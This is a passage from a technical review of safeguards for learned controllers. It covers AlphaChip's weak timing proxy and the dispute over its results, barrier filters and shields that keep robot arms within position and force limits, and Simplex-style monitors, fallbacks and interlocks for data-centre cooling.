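Chen and Han (2026), in *PPAPlace*, looked for the earliest stage at which a layout's timing becomes predictable. They made 20 layouts for each of ten circuits and measured the correlation between the layouts' rankings at several stages and their final rankings by worst slack. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Measured at this stage | Correlation with final timing | Hours per layout |
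|---|---|---|
| Estimated wirelength | −0.03 | Less than 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock network exists | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock network exists | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing after rough routing | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Timing after final routing | 1 | 3.7 |

Among these layouts, estimated wirelength did not help predict the worst slack. All the layouts came from one conventional placer with different settings, so wirelength might still separate a good layout from a terrible one. Rough routing looks like the best compromise, but even 0.2 hours per layout is too long for ordinary reinforcement learning. Evaluating 100,000 layouts would take 20,000 machine-hours with rough routing, compared with 370,000 with final routing.

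Chen and Han therefore trained a neural network to predict the results after rough routing, and used its predictions to adjust the components' positions. On five circuits outside the training data, this improved the worst slack by 22% and the total negative slack by 51% compared with a strong conventional placer. The network ranked only about two in three pairs of layouts correctly, so engineers should check the layouts it ranks highly with the full process.

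AlphaChip's proxy has the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues compared 30 of its layouts for the Ariane processor. The proxy ranked about 70% of pairs correctly by final wire length and 66% by power, but only 53% by worst slack, barely better than chance. In a separate set of runs, two layouts had almost identical proxy costs of 0.964 and 0.965, but total negative slacks of 355 and 164 nanoseconds. Engineers can reduce this risk by routing several good layouts and keeping the best.

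Better rewards could also help. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists considerations that simple rewards omit, such as power delivery and the clear space around macros, and favours learning the reward from experts' layouts.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's team reported in 2021 that AlphaChip could match or beat human experts in under six hours. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, challenged this in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), arguing that the team had withheld critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it. He drew partly on a 2023 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that older methods did better.

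Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the 2023 study had not tested AlphaChip properly. They said it had skipped pre-training (the policy's practice on other designs), used 26 data-collection processes instead of 512, stopped training too early and used older chip technologies. They cited a blind comparison on 20 modules of Google's TPU, its AI processor, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. They also defended the proxy, saying that machine learning often works with goals that correlate only weakly with the real ones.

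In the revised San Diego study, which a journal accepted in December 2025, Cheng and colleagues answered most of these objections by using Google's pre-trained model, 256 collection processes, designs in 7-nanometre technology and twice the suggested number of training rounds. They tested three processor designs, each in three technologies. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and accepts some bad ones early on, achieved a better proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had the lower total negative slack in more than half of the cases, which again shows that proxy cost is a poor predictor of timing.

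A commercial placer produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of the six cases with larger designs. For BlackParrot in an older technology, fine-tuning AlphaChip took about 21,500 processor-hours, counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary processors, while simulated annealing took about 900 and the commercial placer took less than three.

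On public designs, the evidence now clearly favours the critics, but it doesn't show how AlphaChip performs on Google's confidential modules, where it may do better because of its training data and the engineers' experience. Goldie and colleagues say Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. By October 2026, four generations had used AlphaChip, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), an article on the chip-design company that Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded. Production use is good evidence that engineers found these layouts worth manufacturing, but outsiders can't tell how much better they were than the alternatives without seeing the designs and the rival layouts.

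## Keeping robot arms within position, speed and force limits

A robot arm's position, speed and force limits have to hold while it moves, because it carries out each command within milliseconds, sometimes with a person in reach. By contrast, engineers can discard a bad chip layout before the factory makes anything.

### Limits on an arm

Every joint has a range of angles, a top speed and a maximum torque. The hand may have to stay inside a set work area, and the links must not hit the table, nearby objects or each other. The force the tool applies is also limited. Engineers also keep arms away from singularities, which are positions, such as a fully stretched elbow, where the hand cannot move in certain directions. Near a singularity, a small hand movement can require the joints to move very fast.

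What a program commands determines which limits it can check directly. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) classifies the limits by how many steps separate them from the command.

| Limit | If the program commands joint speeds | If the program commands torques |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | Outside its control | Direct check |
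| Joint speed, hand speed | Direct check | One step removed |
| Joint angle, hand position, distance to obstacles | One step removed | Two steps removed |

Torque changes a joint's speed, and speed changes its position. A filter for torque commands therefore has to start braking well before the arm reaches a position limit.

### What ISO 10218 requires

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and a new edition came out in February 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for system integrators, the companies that build a robot into a working installation (RoboticsTomorrow, *Updated ISO 10218*, 2025). Part 2 is 223 pages long (ISO, 2025).

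According to ANSI, the US standards body, the main changes in Part 1 include clearer requirements for functional safety, which concerns how dependably the control system performs its protective functions. Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes for this purpose and specifies a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot. It also includes the rules for people and robots working together, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

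Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says most of the major improvements are in Part 2, which now emphasizes the robot application and robot cell. According to IDEC, which sells automation equipment, an application includes the robot system, workpieces, task program and supporting machinery, and only a whole application can count as collaborative. This makes sense because an arm that is harmless when it carries foam blocks may be dangerous when it carries knives.

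A learned policy probably counts as part of the task program. If so, retraining it changes the application, and the integrator may have to revise the risk assessment, which Part 2 emphasises, according to The Robot Report. This is a good reason to keep protective functions outside the policy, where retraining doesn't affect them.

### How much distance a person needs

One common protection is speed and separation monitoring, which stops the arm before a person can reach it. The minimum distance is

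v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + b + C,

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, t_r the time before the robot starts to brake, t_b the braking time, b the braking distance and C an allowance for errors.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The robot reacts after 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds.

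| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Total before allowances | | 0.89 |

The last calculation uses 0.5 m/s because that is the robot's average speed while it slows from 1 m/s to zero. If the sensor's reading of the person's position can be off by 5 cm and a hand can reach 10 cm past the point that the sensor tracks, the total rises to 1.04 m.

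The person's movement makes up most of the distance, so a robot that reacts and stops faster can reduce it considerably. Each extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 m. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes just as hard, it stops in half the time, and the distance before allowances falls to 0.49 m.

### Correcting commands with a barrier filter

Morton and Pavone's filter handles many limits at once by solving one quadratic programme at every control step. The solution is the command closest to the original command that still meets a barrier condition for every limit.

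For a program that commands joint speeds, the condition caps a joint's speed towards its limit at α times the remaining distance. Morton and Pavone set α to 10 per second. A joint 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its limit may then approach it at up to 2 radians per second, and a joint 0.05 radians away at up to 0.5 radians per second.

For torque commands, the filter has to limit acceleration as well. With the same settings, the acceleration towards the limit may be at most

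100h − 20v,

where h is the remaining angle and v the speed towards the limit. At 0.2 radians and 1 radian per second, this gives zero, so the joint may keep its speed but not increase it. At 1.9 radians per second it gives −18, so the joint must slow down by at least 18 radians per second squared.

If the motors can manage only 8, the joint needs about 0.23 radians to stop and overshoots its limit. These motors cannot meet the barrier condition, although it was achievable in theory. Morton and Pavone acknowledge that adding torque limits to the programme removes the guarantee. When limits conflict, their filter exceeds some of them at a large penalty, an approach they say works in most cases.

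The filter also needs a suitable definition of "closest". An arm with seven joints can usually move its elbow while its hand stays still. If the filter minimises only the overall change in joint motion, it may push the hand off its path. If it minimises only the change in the hand's motion, the elbow may swing needlessly. Morton and Pavone therefore minimise a weighted sum of the change in the hand's motion and the change in the remaining joint motion.

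In simulation, Morton and Pavone drove a seven-joint Franka arm towards its joint limits, a singularity, obstacles and the edges of its work area. The arm broke none of the 168 limits. On a small desktop computer, the filter ran about 1,900 times a second with a full model of the arm's dynamics. It could handle more than 400 limits while running 1,000 times a second, so computing time is no longer a serious obstacle for this method. They had not yet tested the filter on a physical arm.

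Filters for speed commands are simpler, but they assume that the motors reach the commanded speed. In one of Morton and Pavone's fast motions, the motors could not reach it, and the hand left its straight path, though it stayed inside its work area. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) allows for such errors by lowering the maximum speed command. If the actual speed can differ from the command by 0.1 radians per second, the maximum command for a joint 0.2 radians from its limit drops from 2 radians per second to 1.9.

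The size of that margin is based on the arm's measured response, but a heavier load or a worn joint could produce larger errors than those measured. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) addresses this problem by adjusting the constraints when an unknown disturbance changes how the arm moves.

### Always keeping a way to stop

A barrier filter needs the locations of obstacles, but people move unpredictably. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) introduced a shield for learned arm controllers that accounts for everything a person could do before the arm stops, instead of trying to predict what they will do.

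The policy chooses new target angles for the joints every 200 milliseconds. The shield plans a motion towards them, and every 4 milliseconds it checks the next short piece of that motion together with a braking motion that would follow it. If a person could touch the moving arm during either, the arm instead carries out the last braking motion that passed this check.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and each piece of motion that passes the check leaves it with a verified way to stop. This stopping motion plays the same role as the stored plan in a predictive filter.

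For the check, the shield represents the person's body and the arm as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. It enlarges the person's capsules to cover every place the body could reach by the time the arm stops. In the simulations, a joint moving at its top speed of 2 radians per second needed about 0.23 seconds to brake. A person moving at 2 m/s covers about 0.45 m in that time. A slower arm stops sooner, so it can work closer to people.

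The guarantee assumes that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s, that the sensors locate the body within a known error, and that the arm follows its planned path exactly. A motion-capture system can supply the positions, and Thumm and Althoff say light curtains would also work but would make the arm more cautious. Each check took 0.5 milliseconds on average, well within the 4 milliseconds available.

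One experiment compared policies with and without the shield, using a recording of a person walking to a table and working there. With random goals, the unshielded arm had dangerous collisions in about 20% of episodes and the shielded arm had none. Both reached their goals about 65% of the time, and a person blocked many of the remaining goals.

In a harder test, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. The unshielded policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and never learned to get past the person, while the shielded policy learned to go around. Each collision ended the episode, so the shield probably helped by letting the policy practise for longer.

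In about 10% of the random-goal episodes, the simulated person walked into the stopped arm. This is safe under the shield's definition, which excludes violations that others cause and the controller can't avoid. Krasowski and colleagues call such a definition passive safety. A stopped arm with a sharp tool can still injure someone, so the tool needs separate protection. The tests used only one recording of human motion, with varied positions and start times. More varied motion would test the policy's performance more thoroughly, but the proof depends only on the three assumptions.

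### Actions that only produce permitted motions

The barrier filter and the shield both act after the policy has chosen an action. ATACOM, the method introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024), instead redefines the actions so that every one the policy can choose produces a permitted motion.

Suppose the hand must stay on one side of a wall at x = 1 m. The method adds a slack variable μ for the remaining distance, so that x + μ = 1. The points that satisfy this equation with μ ≥ 0 form the constraint manifold. The method translates each action into a motion along this manifold, so the hand can approach the wall only as fast as μ shrinks.

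In a simple version, the speed towards the wall is the action times μ. An action of 1 moves the hand at 0.2 m/s when it is 20 cm away and at 0.02 m/s when it is 2 cm away. Actions parallel to the wall keep their full effect, so the hand can slide along it. The policy can try random actions from the start of training without pushing the hand through the wall.

Unlike projection, this doesn't turn many forbidden proposals into the same permitted action. It also doesn't need optimisation at each step or a backup controller.

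The method needs a model of the arm's dynamics and limits written as smooth functions. Liu and colleagues prove that if disturbances are bounded, violations of the limits are bounded too. These violations may not be zero, so the operator still needs a margin. Computers also move the arm in short straight steps, which can take it off a curved manifold. An earlier version of the method, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), therefore adds a correction that pulls the arm back to the manifold after each step.

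Liu and colleagues used the method to continue training a policy on a real arm that plays air hockey. Earlier work with ATACOM had run only fully trained policies on real robots. Training on hardware lets the policy adapt to wear and to errors in the simulator, but most constrained training methods are too unsafe for it. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops the approach further in simulation, where a KUKA arm must respect joint limits, planes around the table and minimum heights for some of its links.

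### Training models that act on images and instructions

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the bowl" into robot movements. It can handle many tasks and objects, but all the methods above require obstacle positions as numbers, which a VLA doesn't receive. Researchers have tried to make these models safer with constrained training and added filters.

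*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a VLA with Lagrange multipliers. Its simulated robot moves through homes, finds objects and picks them up. The robot incurs a cost when it gets stuck in a corner, hits something it saw earlier, knocks over fragile items, tips an object off an edge or touches dangerous equipment such as a stove. The cost budget was 20% of the cost incurred by a policy trained only to complete tasks.

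| Task | Success, task reward only | Success, with budget | Cost, task reward only | Cost, with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 84% and success rates rose slightly, but the fetching robot still had an average cost of about 8 per episode. Many violations add 1 to the cost for every step they last, so a total of 8 could be one long collision or several short ones. The budget also came from the behaviour of an unsafe policy, whereas an operator would need to base it on how much harm is acceptable.

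When Zhang and colleagues trained the same method in one-room scenes without the hazards, its safety-violation score for finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9. Changing the colours in the test scenes raised the score for fetching to 15.3. A policy that learns safety from examples can therefore become less safe when only the room's appearance changes. The team also ran a policy on a real two-armed robot and reported that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but gave no collision counts.

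Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that a single multiplier makes the policy cautious even where there is no danger. They train a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state, a learned version of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. They then train the policy only on the task in states where the network estimates that the robot can stay safe, and only on safety in all other states.

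For each image, a separate vision-language model supplies the safety score the network needs by answering fixed questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. Across five simulated tasks, the method reduced safety costs by 21 to 74% compared with SafeVLA.

The cost fell most for a Franka arm reaching past an obstacle, from 13.4 to 3.5. The share of attempts that reached the goal without any violation rose from 34%, but still only to 45%. When a simple collision signal replaced the detailed scores, the cost fell further, to 1.2, but only 25% of attempts succeeded. Tayal and Nambi have not yet tested the method on physical robots. *SafeDojo* (2026) also trains with predicted costs, which it gets from a model that predicts the results of the robot's actions as video.

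### Adding a filter to a finished model

Retraining a large model is expensive, and the finished policy still has no hard limits. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, instead added a barrier filter, called AEGIS, to a VLA without changing the model. The filter has to find the obstacle before it can avoid it:

1. A vision-language model looks at the scene, reads the instruction and names the object that the robot is most likely to hit.
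2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn its pixels into points in space.
3. The program removes stray points and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest.
4. A quadratic programme corrects the model's commands to keep this ellipsoid apart from another one around the robot's hand.

The correction itself takes 0.36 milliseconds. In simulated tasks where the hand could move but not rotate, the robot avoided collisions in 77.9% of episodes with the filter and 18.7% without it. With the filter, it also completed more tasks (68.1% compared with 50.9%), partly because it no longer blocked its own way by knocking things over. When the hand could also rotate, the robot avoided collisions in 68.9% of episodes with the filter.

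Hu and colleagues prove that the hand cannot hit the obstacle if the program has chosen the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose it and the hand. More than a fifth of the episodes still had a collision. Most of these collisions happened because the program chose the wrong object, put it in the wrong place or removed too many of its points. Other parts of the arm, which the filter did not protect, also caused some collisions.

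Suppose a bottle is 30 mm closer to the hand than its ellipsoid. The filter stops the hand 10 mm from the ellipsoid and calculates that the limit has held, but the hand has pushed the bottle back by 20 mm. A more accurate solver would not help, because the error is in the position that the filter receives.

An engineer can enlarge the ellipsoid by the largest expected error. But with a 50 mm margin, the hand can pass between two objects only if the gap is at least 100 mm wider than the hand, which rules out many tasks on a crowded table. Enlarging the ellipsoid also does not protect against choosing the wrong object, whatever the margin.

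### How much protection perception loses

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extended this design to protect the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. The filter also follows a moving hazard by tracking points on it in the camera image. In simulation, over six types of movement, the robot disturbed the hazard in 27.3% of episodes, down from 65.6%. It completed the task without disturbing the hazard in 50.4% of episodes, up from 29.4%.

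These figures count any unplanned movement of the hazard by more than 1 mm. If only episodes with recorded contact between the robot and the hazard count, the rates are 53.9% without the filter and 13.2% with it.

Agarwal and Raghunathan gave the filter information of varying quality to find out where protection was lost. In their test, the hazard moved 300 mm and then stopped.

| What the filter knows about the hazard | Episodes with a disturbance |
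|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Position at the start only | 30.3% |
| Detected shape, tracked movement | 22.4% |
| Detected shape, true movement | 20.2% |
| True shape, true movement | 18.4% |

Better perception would reduce the rate from 22.4% to 18.4% at best, so most of the problem in this test has other causes. Several simplifications could explain it. The elbow and upper arm have no protection, the filter only approximates how the links move, and its barrier condition treats the hazard as stationary between updates. If no command meets all the conditions, the program sends the policy's original command. That is a poor default for a safety filter, and braking would be better in most cases.

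Average results can also hide mistakes in naming the hazard. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave the hazard a name that led the filter to protect a different object, leaving the real hazard unprotected. The overall collision rate didn't change.

A small physical robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 attempts with the filter and 13 without it. The sample is small, but the difference in contacts is encouraging.

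The filter took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps, whereas each call to the VLA took 177 milliseconds. If a protective stop had to wait for the VLA, the separation distance in the earlier example would grow by 0.46 m. The stop therefore needs its own sensors and program. None of the VLA results above is good enough to protect people, so an arm that works near people still needs a system like the stopping-motion shield underneath the VLA.

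A filter can also cause failures by moving the robot into situations that were rare in the model's training data. Hu and colleagues saw the robot avoid an obstacle by rising to one such height, then behave erratically and fail the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by collecting more varied demonstrations, so that the training data covers more of the situations a filter may create. This seems worth doing for any model that will run with a filter.

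### When the arm has to touch something

A filter that keeps the arm away from an object is no use for polishing it or pushing a plug into it. Here the limit is on force, which depends on the speed of the arm and the stiffness of whatever it touches. If a moving arm acts like a mass m and hits a surface of stiffness k at speed v, the peak force is about

v√(mk).

For an arm that acts like a mass of 5 kg, with a force limit of 50 newtons:

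| Stiffness of the surface | Peak force at 0.5 m/s | Highest speed that stays within 50 N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 N/mm | 35 N | 0.71 m/s |
| 20 N/mm | 158 N | 0.16 m/s |
| 200 N/mm | 500 N | 0.05 m/s |

If the surface's stiffness is unknown, the controller has to approach at 0.05 m/s in case the surface is the stiffest it might meet. This is safe but slow. A camera or a table of known parts could allow higher speeds for soft objects, but then a perception error can also cause the arm to exceed the force limit.

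Once the arm is in contact and barely moving, the force comes mainly from its motors, so the controller can limit it directly. Morton and Pavone's filter can include such a limit, calculated from the torque commands, which turns part of the force limit into an action limit. This limit doesn't cover the impact, because the arm's momentum adds force beyond what the motors produce.

Another option is impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected the hand to its target position. Suppose this spring has a stiffness of 2 N/mm and the program keeps the target within 10 mm of the hand. The steady force is then at most 20 newtons, however stiff the surface. A learned policy can choose the target freely within that distance. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* combines variable-stiffness impedance control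 with barriers for the work area and the range of the actuators.

Some limits in contact tasks, such as not spilling an open bag, are hard to express as a force or a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) learns a barrier for such limits from camera images. On a real robot, the unfiltered commands always lifted the bag and spilled it. A filter that intervened only at the last moment prevented most of the lifting but hardly let the robot slide the bag along the table, so the method aims to make earlier, gentler corrections. It can compare thousands of possible actions in 10 milliseconds. But because the barrier is learned, the usual proof doesn't apply, and the filter may miss a kind of spill absent from its training data.

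## Monitors, fallback controllers and ageing equipment

A safety filter corrects individual commands but leaves the learned controller running the plant. That is not enough if the controller's program has crashed, a sensor has failed, or the plant has changed so much that the predictions no longer hold. A fallback controller then has to take over, and the operator has to decide in advance when that should happen.

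### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the Simplex architecture. It pairs a high-performing but untrusted controller with a trusted one simple enough to verify. A monitor tracks the system, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the equipment.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. The fast program sorts the list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead.

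A plant is harder to monitor, because often no program can tell whether a command is correct. Sha's monitor instead checks whether the trusted controller could still handle the state the command would lead to. If it could, the monitor allows the command, even if it looks unusual. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it. The Boeing 777 uses a similar principle. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its second controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second one can handle.

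Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a pole balanced on a rotating arm. They calculated a region of angles and speeds from which the trusted controller can bring the pole upright again, and expressed it as

xᵀPx < 1,

where x lists the two angles and two speeds and P is a matrix that sets the region's shape. The value is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor checks it every 2 milliseconds and switches to the trusted controller when it reaches 1. It returns control to the neural network only below 0.1, since a single threshold could make the two controllers alternate rapidly. It also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. In one test, after a hard push, the network was letting the pole fall, and the trusted controller recovered it.

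Nesti and colleagues note that a full guarantee requires the monitor to predict one step ahead, because a single bad command could move the pole beyond the point where it could be recovered before the next check. They omitted this prediction because it would take more computing time, they had defined their region cautiously, and the problem never occurred in their tests. Omitting it is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum but would be a poor precedent for a plant.

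They also ran the network under Linux in a separate partition of the chip, with no direct access to the sensors or the motor, so a crash there doesn't stop the trusted controller. Sha lists this protection among the properties that engineers must verify, along with the trusted controller running on time.

### How early to switch

Suppose a server hall has a limit of 27 °C and can warm by 0.4 °C a minute, and the fallback controller needs three minutes to stop the warming. The hall can gain 1.2 °C in that time, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback by 25.8 °C, or at a lower temperature if the system has further imperfections.

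| What the trigger allows for | Calculation | Latest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback's three minutes | 27 − 3 × 0.4 | 25.8 °C |
| Also a sensor that may read 0.5 °C low | 25.8 − 0.5 | 25.3 °C |
| Also a monitor that checks once a minute | 25.3 − 0.4 | 24.9 °C |
| Also a gradual handover that adds two minutes | 24.9 − 2 × 0.4 | 24.1 °C |

A low trigger uses more energy, because the learned controller can't run the hall any warmer. Basing the trigger on the measured rate of warming would let a steady hall run warmer, but a fixed trigger is safer wherever warming can start suddenly. For example, if a steady hall is allowed to run at a reading of 26.5 °C, and a pump then fails and the hall starts warming at 0.4 °C a minute, it could reach 28.2 °C before the fallback takes effect.

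A faster fallback, or a better estimate of what it can recover from, gives the learned controller more freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, switch among several trusted controllers for a mobile robot, which enlarges the range in which the untrusted controller may act. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the fallback is safe. This permits more capable fallbacks, including neural networks, although a simple one is easier for staff to understand in an emergency.

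### Google's eight safeguards

Google's data centres are the best-known industrial case. From 2016, a learned system recommended cooling settings, which operators entered by hand. The operators found this too much work, so Google let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it does |
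|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions that the system has low confidence in |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again at the data centre |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program in contact with the plant |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Moves the plant to a neutral state if the system breaks a limit |
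| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant after the learned system gives up control |
| Human override | Lets operators overrule the system or switch it off at any time |

In the two-layer verification, the cloud program checks actions against limits the operators defined, and the local control system then checks them against its own list of limits. The second check can catch a fault in the cloud software or a command that changed on the way, but not a faulty temperature sensor that both checks rely on.

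The system fails over only after it has broken a limit, which is later than Simplex allows. This works only if the software's limits are stricter than the equipment's by at least as much as the plant can drift while the fallback takes effect.

Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The restriction may be the most useful precaution, because it keeps the plant away from its limits and close to conditions the networks were trained on. However, Gamble and Gao don't report how often any safeguard had to act, so their account is better evidence of careful design than of how well each safeguard works.

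Later systems follow a similar pattern. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the rule-based controller was the fallback. If anyone switched the learned controller off by hand, it stayed off until the building operator flipped a switch, so a faulty controller could not restart on its own.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports that operators now use learned cooling control more widely, but few details of its safeguards are public. Phaidra and the cloud company CoreWeave are extending Phaidra's controller throughout CoreWeave's liquid-cooled data centres. The investment-research firm Sacra says Phaidra's product has absolute limits and a manual override, but this account is second-hand and doesn't show how these safeguards perform.

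*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) tells infrastructure operators to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI control. Agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote this guidance.

### Interlocks and functional safety

All of these safeguards depend on software. A hard-wired interlock is a circuit that forces equipment into a safe condition without using software. For example, a flow switch can cut power to a chiller's compressor when the water stops moving, whatever set-point a controller has sent.

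Such protection falls under functional safety. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable systems, and IEC 61511 applies to process plants such as refineries. IEC 61511 separates the basic control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set value. The safety system may also use software, but a learned controller belongs in the basic control system.

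The main reason for the separation is that one fault could otherwise disable both systems. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous mistake once a year and the safety system fails 1% of the times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, they coincide once in 100 years. If 5% of the controller's mistakes come from a fault that also disables the safety system, such as a shared sensor that reads low, they coincide about once in 17 years.

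The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) gives four more reasons from IEC 61511. Separation leaves engineers free to change the control system, makes the safety system easier to validate, protects it against intruders and reduces the analysis needed to show that the design is sound. Freedom to change matters most for learned controllers, which engineers may retrain every day.

In the strictest arrangement, the two systems share nothing, not even a network. Newer designs often keep the processors separate but connect them to a common network and sometimes a common engineering workstation. If the workstation is shared, an engineer updating the learned controller could alter the safety program by mistake, so it needs access protection. The 61508 Association also prefers separate teams and test procedures, since one person can make the same mistake in both systems.

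Duplicating a controller doesn't provide independence, because identical copies can share the same software fault. *GURU* (2026) notes that such shared faults are the dominant concern in nuclear plants, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the same weakness in learned components. In *Control systems*, the UK safety regulator HSE recommends using different technologies, such as relief valves, along with physical separation and independent utilities.

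Interlocks protect equipment, sometimes by interrupting the service it provides. A chiller that shuts down for lack of flow avoids damage but stops cooling the hall. The fallback controller should therefore act before the interlocks do. In the example, it could take over at 25.3 °C, while an interlock shuts down servers at 32 °C, the top of the allowable range for class A1 equipment.

Standards for AI are still being developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers the use of conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists the third edition of IEC 61508 as expected in early 2027.

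### When the plant changes

Engineers choose triggers and train controllers for the plant as it is at the time. Luo and colleagues saw their plants change even during three-month trials.

Temperature sensors drifted. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be the same temperature as the water in the shared pipe, but the two sensors often disagreed. The chillers' readings once jumped because someone had recalibrated their sensors.

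A correct repair like this can cause a violation. Luo's learned controller had chosen a set-point of 47 °F, which compensated for a chiller sensor that read 2 °F too high. If a technician corrects that sensor, the same set-point produces 47 °F water, which is above the 45 °F limit. The old controller would still comply because its set-point was 45 °F.

Retraining may correct this only slowly. Luo's networks retrained every day on all the data collected so far, which grew by about 10,000 examples a month, or about 300 a day. If a recalibration took place a month into operation, the first day of new readings would make up only 3% of the data. It would be safer to run the fallback during the repair, then subtract the known 2 °F from the chiller's old readings before retraining.

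Heat exchangers change more slowly, as scale, bacterial films, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months to years. Cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Fouling also weakens the fallback, which uses the same chillers. If the fallback in the server hall starts to need four minutes instead of three, the trigger should fall from 25.3 to 24.9 °C. If new servers warm the hall twice as fast, the trigger should fall from 25.3 to 24.1 °C. The people who install servers may not know that their work affects the trigger, so the operator should recalculate it whenever the load or the equipment changes.

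Software changes too. During the trials, engineers made several revisions to the program that turns the learned controller's choices into equipment commands. After a revision, the same choice may have a different effect from the one recorded in the training data.

Automatic data checks catch only some of these problems. When a reading was missing, Luo's system could use a recent one instead, which is sensible for short gaps. But in a hall that warms by 0.4 °C a minute, a ten-minute-old reading is 4 °C too low. The team found some data faults only by watching the controller closely, or after it had lost control of the plant.

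### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can also check for conditions that differ from the training data and switch to the fallback before any temperature rises. It might measure how far the current readings are from past ones, or how much the outputs of several networks differ. Both methods miss some cases and raise false alarms.

The table shows two settings of a detector over 100 days, for a hypothetical controller that makes 288 decisions a day and faces truly unfamiliar conditions in one of every 1,000 decisions.

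| Setting | Unfamiliar cases caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 26 | 3 | 288 |
| Strict: catches 60%, 0.1% false alarms | 17 | 12 | 29 |

With the sensitive setting, only about 8% of the alarms are real. CISA asks operators to make this comparison between false and real alarms, and warns that alarm errors distract staff and can lead to further mistakes. If each alarm summons a person, the staff will probably start to ignore them. But if each alarm only switches control to the fallback for an hour, the false ones take up about three hours a day and use only some extra energy, so the sensitive setting seems clearly better.

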